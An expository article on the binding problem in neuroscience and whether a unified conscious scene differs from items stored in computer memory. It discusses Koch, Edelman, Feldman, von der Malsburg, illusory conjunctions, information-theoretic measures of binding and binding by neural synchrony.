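# Neural binding and consciousness: does a unified conscious scene differ in kind from a list of items in memory?

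## What is being claimed about brains and computer memory?

In neuroscience and the philosophy of mind, binding means representing which features, objects or roles belong together, as well as that each is present. A person who looks at a red cup beside a blue book sees the red on the cup and the blue on the book, both at once in one scene. Yet different areas of the brain deal with colour, shape and movement, and there seems to be no single area where the results all come together. The binding problem is the question of how the brain still keeps the right things together. Some neuroscientists think that a computer's memory holds items side by side without connecting them, and that this has something to do with why brains are conscious and computers, so far as anyone can tell, are not.

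The neuroscientist Christof Koch summarized this view in a 2009 *Scientific American* column, *A "Complex" Theory of Consciousness*. The column was about integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far a physical system works as a whole. Koch reckoned that his laptop's 60-gigabyte hard disk had more capacity than a lifetime of his memories, but the information on it was not integrated. His family photographs, for example, "are not linked to one another". The disk held pictures of a toddler, a lanky teenager and a grown woman, but in his view the computer did not know that they all showed his daughter. Koch could find meaning in the pictures because his memories are "heavily cross-linked", and he thought that more links gave more meaning.

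In *Building a Picture of the Brain*, Gerald Edelman (1998) contrasts animal memory with computer memory. A computer stores a coded string, and reading it back should return exactly what was stored. The input must arrive in an unambiguous code, and a person must interpret the output. Edelman argues that an animal instead receives ambiguous signals that depend on context, and must sort them into categories for itself. Remembering then means repeating an act, whether a movement or a thought, in changed circumstances, and the circuits involved may differ from those used last time. He calls this kind of memory "recategorical, not strictly replicative" and compares it to meltwater from a glacier, in which freezing and thawing rearrange the rivulets on the mountainside but the same pond fills at the bottom.

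Edelman contrasted the conscious scene with the replicated record. He proposed that signals run back and forth between the brain areas that categorise what an animal perceives and the areas that hold memories of what has mattered to it, a process he called "reentry". This exchange lets the animal connect events around it, "whether they are causally related or merely contemporaneous", into a scene that lasts a few seconds at most, which he named the "remembered present". An animal without it could still respond to particular stimuli, but could not put them together. In an interview with Kruglinski (2009), *What Makes You Uniquely "You"?*, he imagined two animals at dusk when the wind shifts and something whooshes through the grass. The animal that has integrated the image of a tiger runs, while the one that only gets the signals stays where it is.

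Mountcastle (1998) agreed with Edelman. In an essay for the same issue of the journal *Daedalus*, he called the comparison of the brain to a standard digital computer "wholly fallacious". He also listed as a well-established principle of brain science that recalled memories are constructions, not replications.

### Representations, active and stored

A representation is a state of a brain or machine that carries information about something and can guide what the system does. Neurons that fire when a vertical edge comes into view represent the edge if the rest of the brain can use their firing. A number stored in a thermostat's chip represents the room's temperature, and the thermostat uses it to control the boiler. Edelman used the word more narrowly, for a coded message that something else reads, so he denied that the brain's memory is representational. He anticipated the reply that the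 whole set of circuits able to repeat a performance could be called a representation of it. He resisted this, arguing that no fixed code stands for the memory and that the circuits keep changing. In the wider sense defined above, the circuits still represent something, and his objection applies only to codes.

A representation is active while it takes part in ongoing firing or computation. It is stored while it sits in synapses (the junctions between neurons) or in memory cells and has no effect until something retrieves it. For example, the name of a primary-school teacher is stored for most of adult life and becomes active briefly when somebody asks for it. Edelman applied this distinction to the brain. He wrote that changes in the synapses are essential to a memory but are not the memory itself, which exists only when the circuits run.

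Koch compared the pictures stored on a disk with the memories stored in his head, nearly all of which he was not thinking about at the time, while Edelman compared an active scene with a stored record. In a machine, the counterpart of Edelman's scene would be whatever a running program is working on. A hard disk with the power off is closer to a brain in deep sleep.

We also need to distinguish two kinds of consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when tasting coffee or having a headache. A state is access conscious if its content is available for report, reasoning and the control of action. The two usually occur together in people, so it is easy to present evidence about one and draw a conclusion about the other. When somebody reports seeing a red cup, the report directly shows that the information was available for reporting.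 Concluding that there was also an experience of red takes a further inference, which is very safe for a healthy adult but much less safe for an anaesthetised monkey or a computer.

### Kinds of binding

The name "the binding problem" is misleading because there are several such problems. The computer scientist Jerome Feldman (2012), announcing his review of them, counted "at least four distinct problems" with different computational and neural requirements. *The necessity of connection structures in neural models of variable binding* (van der Velde and de Kamps, 2015) lists the four as coordination, the subjective unity of perception, the binding of visual features, and variable binding.

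Coordination is the most general binding problem and is not specific to brains. Any large system whose information is scattered among its parts has to combine enough of it to act sensibly. An earlier draft, Feldman (2010), *The Binding Problem(s)*, illustrates this with the failure of American intelligence at Christmas 2009, when a man carrying explosives boarded a series of flights and reached Detroit despite several warning signs. Public accounts identified fourteen separate failures to put information together. An organisation that succeeds acts as one even though nobody in it understands the whole operation, and Feldman concluded that coherent behaviour does not require the unified perception people experience.

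Feature binding is the joining of properties such as colour and shape to the right object. In Feldman's example, people who see a red circle and a blue square don't get the colours the wrong way round, even though a swap would leave the same colours and shapes in view. He thought the reason was fairly well understood. The eyes fix on about three places a second, and there is usually one item of interest at each, so its features arrive together in time and space.

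Variable binding, or role binding, assigns things to their roles in a relation. "John gives Mary a book" and "Mary gives John a book" contain the same people, object and act, but anyone who hears the first sentence can say who ended up with the book. People can do this with sentences they have never heard before, even when the names are new to them. Feldman judged in 2010 that theorists had produced ingenious models of how neurons might do this, but that no experiment had confirmed any of them.

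Feldman considered the last of the four, the subjective unity of perception, to be the deepest. People experience a detailed and stable visual world that fills the whole field of view, but there is overwhelming evidence that the brain contains no such detailed, full-field picture. In his opinion, science had no explanation for why people experience the world this way.

Revonsuo (1999), in *Binding and the Phenomenal Unity of Consciousness*, separated statements of the binding problem that mention consciousness from those that do not. He used "stimulus-related binding" for any neural process that recovers the unity of an object in the world, whether or not the animal is conscious of it. He used "consciousness-related binding" for whatever in the brain produces the unity of an object, or of a whole scene, as someone experiences it.

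He supports the division with cases in which one seems to occur without the other. Neurons in anaesthetised animals synchronise their firing in response to the overall properties of a visual stimulus, so some kind of binding may occur when there is presumably no experience to unify. Conversely, dreams are full of coherent people and things that match no object in front of the sleeper's eyes. A random-dot stereogram is a milder case, because a viewer who fuses the images from the two eyes sees a solid three-dimensional shape where the page has only randomly scattered dots.

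Revonsuo's distinction does not match Feldman's categories exactly. Subjective unity is entirely a matter of consciousness, and coordination need not involve consciousness at all, but feature binding can fall on either side, depending on whether one asks how the brain registers that the circle is red or how the circle comes to look red. People can easily talk past each other here, as an exchange about the binding problem shows. Francis Crick and Koch wrote in 1990 that the problem was how neurons in many visual areas "temporarily become active as a unit". The philosopher John Searle objected that this was one possible approach to solving the problem, not the problem itself. Revonsuo's reading is that Searle meant the unity of experience, whereas Crick and Koch were describing a mechanism. A more recent paper, *Integrated Information Theory and the Phenomenal Binding Problem*, similarly classes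 the perceptual and cognitive binding problems as functional and treats the phenomenal one separately.

Koch's photographs concern a different kind of link from the one that joins the red colour to the cup's shape. Each picture presumably shows the girl with her hair on her own head. What the computer lacks is closer to what Revonsuo calls semantic-conceptual binding, which connects a thing one perceives to what one knows about it. He notes that patients with semantic dementia, who have lost much of that knowledge, typically see perfectly well but can say little more about a thing than that it is, for instance, an animal. The photograph example also involves keeping track of one person through many changes.

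### Four statements in one claim

The idea that consciousness depends on something brains have and computer memory lacks combines at least four claims. Evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

1. Brains bind active representations into scenes.
2. Computer memory holds unconnected items.
3. The difference is one of kind, and not merely of degree.
4. Consciousness depends on the difference.

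Ordinary experiments can test the claim about brains. Researchers can look for situations in which people match the wrong colour to a shape, and can record from neurons while people match them correctly. The claim about computers raises an engineering question, and the answer may depend on whether one examines a bare disk, a database on the disk, or a running program.

A difference in kind between brains and computer memory would remain however many links were added to the memory, whereas a difference of degree would shrink with each one. In his text, Koch leans towards a difference of degree. He says that meaning grows with the number of connections, and integrated information theory assigns each system a quantity, which computers can also have if the causal relations among their transistors and memory elements are complex enough. Edelman came closer to a difference in kind, since he thought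 it "senseless" to lump the shifting circuits of biological memory together with coded storage. But he was distinguishing two ways of remembering, not biological tissue from silicon. He told Kruglinski that scientists would someday make a conscious artifact, and his institute was building robots controlled by simulated brains that ran on computers.

Saying that consciousness "depends" on a unified scene could mean that the scene is necessary for consciousness or that it is also sufficient. Edelman treated it as necessary when he wrote that the ability to construct a scene is essential for primary consciousness, which he attributed to dogs as well as people. According to the theory Koch was presenting, a thing's level of consciousness corresponds to the amount of integrated information it has, so enough of it would also be sufficient. Someone could accept everything said about brains and computers,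 agree that the difference is one of kind, and still reject both of these views, for instance because they think that the brain binds information unconsciously and that experience comes from something else.

### Three senses of "integrated"

Much of the difficulty in assessing Koch's example comes from the word "integrated", which has three senses in this discussion.

The first kind of integration is in the content, meaning that the system represents its items as related to one another, as a family tree does and a heap of unlabelled portraits does not. The second is causal, meaning that the physical parts of a system affect one another so that the whole does what the separated parts could not. The third is phenomenal unity, in which someone has several experiences together as parts of one experience, such as hearing rain while tasting soup.

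It is easy to find examples of linked content without causal interaction, and the reverse. A card index with careful cross-references has richly linked content, but the cards don't affect one another. The parts of a car engine constantly push one another, but the engine doesn't represent any items as related. Phenomenal unity is harder to separate from the other two by example, because everyone who can report on it has a brain with plenty of both. But the definitions differ, and rain and soup can be part of one unified experience even if they have little to do with each other beyond occurring at the same time.

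Koch's Scientific American column uses all three senses of integration within a few paragraphs. Koch starts with phenomenal unity. He says that whatever a person is conscious of comes to the mind whole and "cannot be subdivided". Nobody can choose to see only the left half of the visual field, for example. He then turns to causal integration, saying that "a multitude of causal interactions" among parts of the brain underlies this unity, and that consciousness fades when brain areas disconnect in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. His next point is about content. The information on a hard disk "is not integrated", he says, because the photographs have no links between them and the computer cannot tell whose face they show. After a sentence about cross-linked memories, which also concerns content, he uses "Indeed" to return to the theory, in which the amount of integration is a property of causally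 interacting parts.

Each step may be defensible, but each needs its own argument. Other writers have made the case against computers without appealing to links between records. *Does Machine Understanding Require Consciousness?*, a 2022 paper, points to the loops of activity that run forward and backward through the brain and, on one theory, bind many contents into a single state of mind. It finds similar loops much harder to imagine in today's digital hardware. That argument goes directly from causal integration to phenomenal unity, so it doesn't depend on whether the machine stores any photographs. Koch's example, by contrast, depends on what the files contain. A program that labelled every picture of the girl with her name and recorded that she was the owner's daughter would supply at least some of the links he found missing, without changing the disk's wiring.

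## Why are features that are active together not yet a scene?

Suppose a brain has separate groups of neurons for red, blue, cups and books, and each group fires whenever its feature is anywhere in view. All four groups fire when a red cup stands beside a blue book, and the same four fire when a blue cup stands beside a red book. From this activity, the rest of the brain can tell which features are in view, but not which colour belongs to which object. The timing doesn't show which features belong together, because all four groups are active at once in both cases.

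### Rosenblatt's four detectors

The American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt ran into this difficulty with the perceptron, an early artificial neural network he had invented. Rosenblatt (1962) described a perceptron with four output units, two for shape and two for position. He proposed training it on single shapes until one shape unit responded to a triangle and the other to a square, wherever they were. One position unit would respond to anything in the top half of the field, and the other to anything in the bottom half. He then considered what would happen with a triangle and a square in view at once.

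In *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function* (1995), the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg reduced the example to four neurons. In the table, 1 means that a neuron fires and 0 that it does not.

| Scene | Triangle | Square | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle at the top, nothing else | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Square at the top, nothing else | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Triangle at the top, square at the bottom | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
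| Square at the top, triangle at the bottom | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A fifth neuron could be added to detect a square at the top by firing whenever the "square" and "top" neurons are both active. This works when there is only one shape, but the neuron also fires, wrongly, when the triangle is at the top and the square is at the bottom. No neuron or network that receives only these four signals can distinguish that scene from one with the square at the top and the triangle at the bottom, because the last two rows of the table are identical. Counting doesn't help either, since both scenes contain one triangle, one square, one thing at the top and one at the bottom.

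A detector that responds to triangles in any position is useful because whatever the animal learns about triangles in one place then applies everywhere else. The image on the retina is unambiguous, and von der Malsburg pointed out that the ambiguity comes from this kind of generalization. The shape neurons ignore position and vice versa, so their combined activity doesn't specify which shape is where.

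Rosenblatt's remedy was to add feedback connections from the output units to the middle layer, half excitatory and half inhibitory. If the triangle unit comes on just before the square unit, its feedback changes which middle units are active. The new set overlaps more with the units that were active when the network learned to answer "triangle, top" than with those for "square, bottom", which biases the position units towards "top". Rosenblatt predicted that the network would settle on a consistent description of one shape instead of combining one's shape with the other's position. Which shape it described would depend on chance, although he thought that a spoken word, fed in through a second set of inputs, could influence the outcome.

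He regarded this as a simple case of selective attention. However, the network gets the pairing right by ignoring one of the objects. A scene would contain both the triangle and the square, but the network never represents them together.

Another solution is to have a separate neuron for every combination, such as one for squares at the top. This works for small problems, but the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of features. With twelve kinds of feature (colour, shape, size and so on) and ten possible values of each, 120 detectors cover all the features, but covering every combination would take 10¹² (a trillion), more than ten times the number of neurons in a human brain. Von der Malsburg accepted that all neurons respond to combinations of some sort, but objected that there can't be a neuron for every combination, and that a brain can't grow a new one the moment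 somebody first sees, for example, a purple teapot on a ladder.

In *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function*, von der Malsburg (1981) argued that many difficulties of brain theory arose because the conventional theory had no way to express relations between active cells, such as that they represent parts of the same object. As a result, when several objects are in view, all their feature cells merge into one undifferentiated set, a problem he later named the "superposition catastrophe".

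The problem also arises when each feature is represented by a pattern of activity across many units rather than by a single neuron. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) illustrate this in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*. If red, green, apple and pear each have their own pattern, adding the four patterns together gives the same total for a red apple and a green pear as for a green apple and a red pear. Greff and colleagues call the result an "indiscriminate bag of features".

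### How much does a feature list leave open?

We can quantify what is missing. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers definitions that were devised to measure binding in artificial vision models but apply to any representation.

The analysis starts with a fixed set of features and a fixed set of possible objects, each a distinct combination of features. The feature code, F, is a string of ones and zeros recording whether each feature is present anywhere in the scene. The object code, O, does the same for each possible object. With two colours and two shapes, the digits of F stand for red, blue, circle and square, in that order, and the digits of O stand for a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square.

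- A red circle with a blue square has F = (1, 1, 1, 1) and O = (1, 0, 0, 1).
- A red square with a blue circle has F = (1, 1, 1, 1) and O = (0, 1, 1, 0).

Anyone who knows O can work out F, but F is the same for both scenes and so does not determine O.

Let Z be a representation of the scene, such as the activity of a set of neurons. The remaining ingredient is entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. If there are N equally likely possibilities, the entropy is log₂ N, so two possibilities make one bit and four make two bits. Huang and colleagues define binding information as the amount by which the representation reduces uncertainty about which objects are present:

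I(O;Z) = H(O) − H(O|Z)

Here H(O) is the uncertainty before consulting the representation and H(O|Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

Part of this reduction may come from the features alone. If Z shows that there is nothing blue in the scene, that already rules out blue circles and blue squares without any pairing of colours with shapes. To remove this part, Huang and colleagues define the binding information that remains once the features are known:

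I(O;Z|F) = H(O|F) − H(O|Z,F)

Because F follows from O, this works out as I(O;Z) − I(F;Z), the information about objects minus the information about features.

In the simplest case, a scene has n colours and n shapes, and each colour goes with exactly one shape. The first colour could go with any of the n shapes, the second with any of the remaining n − 1, and so on, so there are n! possible scenes (n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n). If these are equally likely, a perfect list of features leaves log₂(n!) bits of uncertainty about which scene it is. For two colours and two shapes this is 1 bit, or one yes-or-no question. With three of each there are 6 scenes and 2.58 bits, and with seven of each there are 5,040 scenes and 12.3 bits.

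If a representation contains only the feature list, I(O;Z|F) is zero for any n. A representation can also supply part of the missing information. With three colours and three shapes, a representation that reliably pairs one colour with its shape reduces the six possible scenes to two, which supplies 1.58 of the 2.58 bits needed to identify the scene.

Adding more features to the list can make it more ambiguous. Positions, for example, help only if each is recorded together with the thing that occupies it. If the list records the three objects' different positions without attaching them to anything, there are 3! ways to assign the colours to the shapes and another 3! ways to assign the positions. The list then fits 36 possible scenes, and identifying the right one takes another 5.17 bits of information.

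One-to-one pairing is a fairly simple case, because objects in real scenes often share a colour or a shape. Suppose that red, blue, circle and square are all present, but there can be any number of objects. The scene might then contain a red square, a red circle and a blue circle. Seven different combinations of objects fit the list, compared with two under one-to-one pairing, so the uncertainty rises from 1 bit to 2.81. Huang and colleagues calculated the uncertainty for seven colours and seven shapes, all present, in a picture with up to 24 different objects. It was 47.73 bits, or about 230 trillion possible scenes.

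Huang and colleagues prove that processing inside a deterministic network can never add binding information to what was in its input. The image that enters the eye already contains all the information about which colour is on which shape, and so does a photograph. Binding must therefore preserve these pairings while the system generalizes across positions, sizes and lighting, and keep them in a form that the rest of the system can use, rather than create missing information. The measure I(O;Z) does not test for use because, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, their method detects what an outside decoder could extract from a representation, whether or not the system itself ever uses it. A clear photograph of a red cup and a blue book would get the maximum score, although no part of the photograph uses the pairings. Because a representation, as defined here, must be able to guide what the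 system does, high binding information is necessary for binding but not sufficient.

The object code is also still a list, although a list of objects is better than a list of properties. It includes the red cup and the blue book but not whether the cup is on the book or to the left of it. If the features include locations, the code can attach a location to each object, as Huang and colleagues suggest for telling apart two objects that are otherwise alike. Relations such as "on" or "chases" need role binding as well, so feature binding alone does not produce a scene.

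### Right features, wrong objects

People sometimes register features but pair them wrongly. Treisman and Gelade proposed in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* (1980) that people must attend to one object at a time to combine its features correctly. If so, people whose attention is spread over several objects should combine features that did not occur together. Treisman and Schmidt reported such errors in 1982 and named them illusory conjunctions.

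In one task, people saw a brief flash of coloured letters with a black digit at each end of the row. They had to report the digits first and then whatever they had seen of the letters. Reporting the digits first kept their attention spread across the display. *Illusory conjunctions and the cerebral hemispheres* recounts that observers who see a flash of blue As and red Bs quite often report a blue B or a red A. They less often report a green A or a blue D, which would include a colour or letter that was not in the display.

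Wrong pairings of colours and letters could come from guessing. Someone who sees the letter B but misses its colour has to name some colour, and will sometimes name one that belonged to another letter. A search version of the task controls for this. People looked for a target such as a red N. Some displays without the target still contained both of its features, with an N in another colour and a different letter in red. Others had an N but nothing red, such as a green N, a brown X and a blue S, so people could report the target only if they misperceived a feature. The five possible colours and five possible letters were chosen so that a random misperception was as likely to produce a feature in the display as one outside it. People wrongly reported the target 35 percent of the time when its features were on different letters, and 22 percent of the time when one feature was missing. They detected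 the target 68 percent of the time when it was present. The 13-point gap between the two error rates is a better estimate of how often features recombined than the raw rate of 35 percent.

The role of attention is less certain. According to *Illusory conjunctions*, a later critical study, Treisman and Schmidt found more pairing errors than feature errors only when attention was under load. But the load condition also differed in how long the display lasted, how uncertain people were about where to look, and how soon they could answer. People who had to wait before answering could forget the pairing after seeing it correctly, which would make the error one of memory rather than perception. Other experimenters had trouble producing illusory conjunctions at all until they copied an earlier procedure exactly.

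However, guessing and forgetting do not explain all false pairings. Later experiments found more false pairings between items of similar colour than between items of dissimilar colour, even when people identified the individual features almost perfectly. In those cases, the observers made their mistakes in assigning features to objects.

Ana Chica and colleagues compared brain activity when people combined features correctly with activity when they did not, in work presented at the Vision Sciences Society symposium *Reimagining the binding problem(s) for the 21st century* in May 2026. In brain scans, correct trials had more activity in a distributed set of regions and stronger coupling between areas at the back of the brain and parietal and frontal areas. Incorrect trials had a stronger early response in the first visual areas. These findings are correlational, and a similar pattern might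 appear if a person was simply more alert on some trials.

### Is there anything to bind?

In *Beyond binding*, Scholte and de Haan (2025) argue that neuroscientists created the binding problem by assuming that the visual system separates an object's features. In the traditional view, area V4 processes colour and area MT (also called V5) processes motion, so something must recombine the results. If the visual system never separates the features, it doesn't need to recombine them.

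Several kinds of evidence count against the traditional picture, in which different parts of the visual cortex process different features. Early recordings found neurons tuned to colour in one place and to motion in another, but the experimenters rarely tested the same neurons for other properties. When researchers imaged the visual cortex of ferrets while varying orientation, length, direction and speed together, they found that different combinations of these features could activate the same populations of neurons.

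Brain damage is also less selective than textbooks suggest. The patient L.M., famous for apparently losing only the ability to see motion, could still detect slow movement and had trouble with some two-dimensional shapes. M.S., a standard example of pure colour blindness caused by brain damage, also had difficulty recognizing objects and faces.

Scholte and de Haan's own group tested more than 300 stroke patients on eight visual features, including colour, shape, texture and motion. They found no consistent link between losing the ability to perceive any one feature and damage to a particular region, not even between loss of colour perception and damage to V4. They did find the expected link between damage to the earliest visual areas and blind regions in the visual field, so the study could detect effects of location.

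Scholte and de Haan think illusory conjunctions occur when a laboratory display combines features in ways that nature does not. Real features occur together predictably. Ripe fruit, for example, has a characteristic colour, texture and curvature, and a visual system that has learned such regularities can rely on them. It fails mainly on brief flashes of arbitrary combinations, which people rarely see outside the laboratory.

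Natural regularities reduce H(O|F). Suppose that yellow, red, a banana and a tomato are in view. If experience makes a yellow banana with a red tomato 99 percent likely and the reverse 1 percent likely, the uncertainty is only 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit when both pairings are equally likely. Binding then has very little uncertainty left to resolve. But this works only for things that have a usual colour. Scholte and de Haan introduce the binding problem with a red car and a blue bicycle, and natural regularities don't determine which one is red. Cars, bicycles, cups, books and clothes come in arbitrary colours, yet people easily see which colour belongs to which object when they have time to look. Their brains must therefore get the missing bit from the scene itself.

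Evidence that neurons respond to several features at once is also not enough to show binding, because it matters how the neurons combine those features. Suppose a neuron's response to an object is the sum of its responses to the object's colour and shape: 10 for red, 2 for blue, 6 for a circle and 1 for a square. A red circle and a blue square give 16 + 3 = 19, and a red square and a blue circle give 11 + 8 = 19. The neuron responds to both colour and shape but cannot distinguish the two scenes, and adding more neurons like it will not help. The totals differ only if some neurons respond to a combination of features by more or less than the sum of their responses to each feature. If a red circle produced an extra 5, the totals would be 24 and 19.

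So it matters which kind of mixing the human brain has. JohnMark Taylor and Yaoda Xu reported at the Vision Sciences Society symposium that brain scans showed information about both colour and form in almost every region of the ventral visual pathway, which runs along the underside of the brain and helps us recognize objects. This fits Scholte and de Haan's claim that features share the same tissue. Yet the regions generally carried information about the two features separately, not about their particular combinations, so sharing tissue did not amount to binding. The result is hard to interpret as firm evidence against binding, though, because a brain scan averages over very many neurons, and signals from cells that prefer red circles could cancel out those from neighbours that prefer red squares.

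In *Feature binding in biological and artificial vision*, Roelfsema and Serre (2026) replied to Scholte and de Haan's article. Their opponents summarize the reply as arguing that seeing coherent objects generally requires the brain to bind features across separate maps. Roelfsema (2023) had already argued that there is a binding problem and that the brain solves it by spreading attention through an object.

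In their rejoinder, *Beyond binding*, Scholte and de Haan (2026) concede more than the original article's tone might suggest. They now summarize their view as specialization without segregation. In V4, for example, some patches respond especially strongly to colour and others to form, but both kinds carry information about both features. They agree with Roelfsema and Serre that the brain needs attention, grouping and recurrent processing when the task is to judge a relation, and when natural regularities fail, as they do in clutter, in camouflage or when one thing partly hides another. In their view, recognizing a hand is nearly automatic, but seeing whose hand it is takes binding. They now ask when explicit binding becomes necessary, rather than whether the brain binds at all.

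Researchers still disagree about the ordinary case. Scholte and de Haan hold that in natural scenes the first forward sweep of activity through the visual system already makes many combinations of features available, and that attention only sharpens them. Roelfsema and Serre hold that a further step is normally required. Training may change which combinations need that step. Peter Tse and colleagues told the symposium that with practice people can search for a combination almost as efficiently as for a single feature, and that the improvement carries over to untrained combinations. This suggests that the brain can make a slow operation fast, though a dedicated neuron for each practised combination would not explain the transfer.

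A brain may also benefit from keeping some features partly apart, even though it then has to join them. Anne Sereno and Zhixian Han compared artificial networks that had separate pathways for identity and location with networks that had a single pathway. The two-pathway networks were more accurate and needed less training, and their advantage grew with the number of objects. These simulations show that partial separation can help, but not that evolution favoured it for this reason. They are still some evidence against the view that the separation is only a mistake in how neuroscientists have described the brain.

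## How could neurons join features into objects?

When someone sees a red cup and a blue book, the brain has to mark the red as belonging to the cup. Neuroscientists have proposed four main ways for neurons to do this. A single neuron could respond to a whole combination of features. Selective attention could pick out one place at a time and join the features there. Neurons that represent the same object could fire in synchrony, or they could all fire faster than the neurons that represent everything else. The brain could use more than one of these methods, and attention may simply consist of this faster firing.

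### Neurons tuned to combinations

The simplest method is a fixed connection. Suppose a neuron receives signals from cells that respond to red and cells that respond to vertical lines, at the same place in the visual field, and fires only when both kinds are active. Its firing then indicates a red vertical line at that place. The visual cortex contains many neurons that respond to combinations, which Roelfsema calls "base groupings". Neurons further along the visual pathway respond to larger combinations, such as the head, legs, trunk and stripes of a zebra. Base groupings are quick because the first sweep of activity through the visual areas takes only about 100 milliseconds.

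Fixed connections can join features at the same location without requiring an unmanageable number of neurons, as Shadlen and Movshon (1999) pointed out in *Synchrony Unbound*. The early visual areas form maps of the visual field, so a colour and an orientation at one spot already share a position in these maps. Joining the parts of whole objects this way would take far too many neurons, because the parts can be far apart and in any arrangement.

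A brain could have neurons for small, overlapping combinations of features, with the whole population specifying the object. *The Importance of Being Relevant* (Jaswal, 2012) describes proposals of this sort by Randall O'Reilly and colleagues. With twelve kinds of feature and ten values for each, covering every full combination would take a trillion neurons. If each neuron instead responds to just one pair of values, such as red with round, there are 66 ways to choose two kinds of feature and 100 pairs of values for each, which makes 6,600 neurons for each place.

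However, pairs still leave some scenes ambiguous. Consider two groups of four objects:

- A large red circle, a small red square, a small blue circle and a large blue square.
- A small red circle, a large red square, a large blue circle and a small blue square.

Both groups contain every pairing of colour with shape, of colour with size and of shape with size. Neurons that respond to pairs would therefore all be active for both groups, even though the groups share no objects. Neurons that respond to triples would distinguish the groups, but the problem would return if the objects had a fourth feature.

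Combination neurons also leave out detail. A zebra neuron is useful because it fires for many different pictures of zebras, but this also means its firing doesn't show which contours in view belong to the zebra. Somebody who wants to pick up one toy from a full box needs to know which edges belong to that toy. Roelfsema thinks this takes a second, flexible process, which he calls "incremental grouping". It can join features in an arrangement that nobody has seen before.

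Even when an object is familiar, the brain may have to work out which features belong to it. Wyatte, Herd and colleagues simulated the recognition of a fish in *The role of competitive inhibition and top-down feedback in binding* (2012). At first, many of the model's neurons fired, including some for features that fish don't have. The neurons that best fitted the picture then inhibited the others, and feedback from later layers strengthened the best-fitting ones. When the experimenters hid half of the fish, these neurons lost their advantage and the wrong features stayed active. The model works by letting one interpretation suppress the others, without a special binding signal.

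### Attention to one place at a time

In Treisman and Gelade's feature integration theory, the brain uses location to join features. It first registers colours, orientations and other simple features across the whole visual field at once, each kind on its own map. A master map marks the locations where something is present. Attention then selects one location on the master map, which gives access to the features there on all the feature maps. The brain combines those features into a temporary record of one object, and attention moves on. For the cup and the book, attention might go first to the left, where the brain joins red with the cup, then to the right, where it joins blue with the book.

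This account predicts that a single red line among green ones will stand out immediately, because activity anywhere on the map for red is enough to reveal it. A red vertical line among green vertical and red horizontal ones should take longer to find, since no single map reveals it and people have to attend to the items one by one. Treisman and her colleagues found that people were slow at the second kind of search.

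The parietal lobes, towards the top and back of the head, help to direct attention to places. A patient with parietal damage, R.M., attributed one letter's colour to another on 23 percent of trials, even when he could look at simple coloured letters for as long as ten seconds. Healthy people make such errors, called illusory conjunctions, mainly when a display is very brief. Another patient with damage on both sides, G.K., could assemble lines into shapes but could not match the shapes with their colours, according to Jaswal. Joining lines into a shape may therefore depend less on the parietal lobes than joining a colour to the shape does.

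Experimenters have also disturbed the parietal cortex of healthy people with magnetic pulses. Jaswal reports that the pulses increased pairing errors only when delivered 150 to 200 milliseconds after the display appeared. By then the first sweep of activity has passed through the visual areas, so the timing suggests that correct pairing depends on later signals.

But location can't be the whole answer, because people can attend to one of two objects that overlap in the same place. Most objects also cover many places, and attending to one place on a zebra doesn't reveal which other places belong to the same animal. The theory also describes attention as a psychological process, and leaves open how, once attention has joined "red" and "cup", the firing of their neurons differs from that of the neurons for "blue" and "book".

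### Firing in step

Von der Malsburg proposed in 1981 that neurons join features into objects through the timing of their firing, an idea called binding by synchrony. A neuron's firing rate would still indicate how well its preferred feature matched the scene, while the exact moments at which it fired would indicate which object the feature belonged to.

Suppose every neuron involved fires 40 times a second, or once every 25 milliseconds. The table gives the first three firing times, in milliseconds, for two scenes with the same features.

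| Neurons for | Red cup and blue book | Blue cup and red book |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0, 25, 50 | 0, 25, 50 |
| Cup | 0, 25, 50 | 12, 37, 62 |
| Blue | 12, 37, 62 | 12, 37, 62 |
| Book | 12, 37, 62 | 0, 25, 50 |

The firing rates are the same in both scenes, but the timing differs. The brain needs no new neurons for a new combination of features, because the same neurons can fire with one group now and with another a moment later. *Spectral dependence as a framework for neural coordination* quotes an early conjecture that the timing could also send signals from different objects down different paths, so that they interfered less.

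Charles Gray, Wolf Singer and colleagues found evidence for the idea in cats in 1989. They recorded from separate groups of neurons in the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. The neurons often fired in a gamma rhythm, roughly 30 to 80 cycles a second. Two groups were more strongly synchronized when a single long bar of light crossed both groups' regions of the visual field than when two shorter bars did. Roelfsema describes a later experiment in cats in which neurons that responded to the same surface were more synchronized than neurons that responded to different surfaces.

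One of Shadlen and Movshon's objections was that synchrony might signal the result of binding but does not explain how the brain arrives at it. In one of their examples, four arrows overlap, and two edges that line up and have the same colour belong to different arrows. A V1 neuron responds only to a small region of the scene, so neurons that synchronized according to colour and alignment would join the wrong edges. To join the right ones, the visual system has to work out which arrow is in front, and areas beyond V1 probably do that. It isn't obvious why V1 should then have to represent the answer again.

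Critics also asked which neurons would detect the synchrony. A neuron that detects when the cells for "red" and "cup" are firing together is a red-cup neuron, and synchrony was supposed to make such neurons unnecessary.

Their third objection was that spikes (neurons' electrical pulses) can arrive together by chance. If a neuron has ten inputs, each firing at random ten times a second, the chance that three more spikes arrive within 5 milliseconds after a given spike is only about 1.4 percent. A neuron that required four spikes in that time would fire by accident about once a second, so genuine synchrony would stand out. But Shadlen and Movshon estimated that a cortical neuron receives several hundred excitatory spikes for each one it sends out. With 300 inputs firing ten times a second, about 15 spikes would arrive by chance in any 5 milliseconds, and it would be hard for the neuron to distinguish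 the meaningful ones.

Roelfsema helped develop the synchrony hypothesis with Singer in the 1990s, but he now concludes that synchrony is unrelated to binding. One reason is that gamma synchrony falls to nothing between neurons more than a few millimetres apart, whereas the V1 neurons that respond to the head and the legs of one giraffe can be centimetres apart. Synchrony between different areas is also weak. In one experiment, neurons in the next visual area, V2, fired about 3 milliseconds after those in V1. This delay is expected if signals are passing forward, but over a longer chain of areas the delays would put the neurons out of synchrony.

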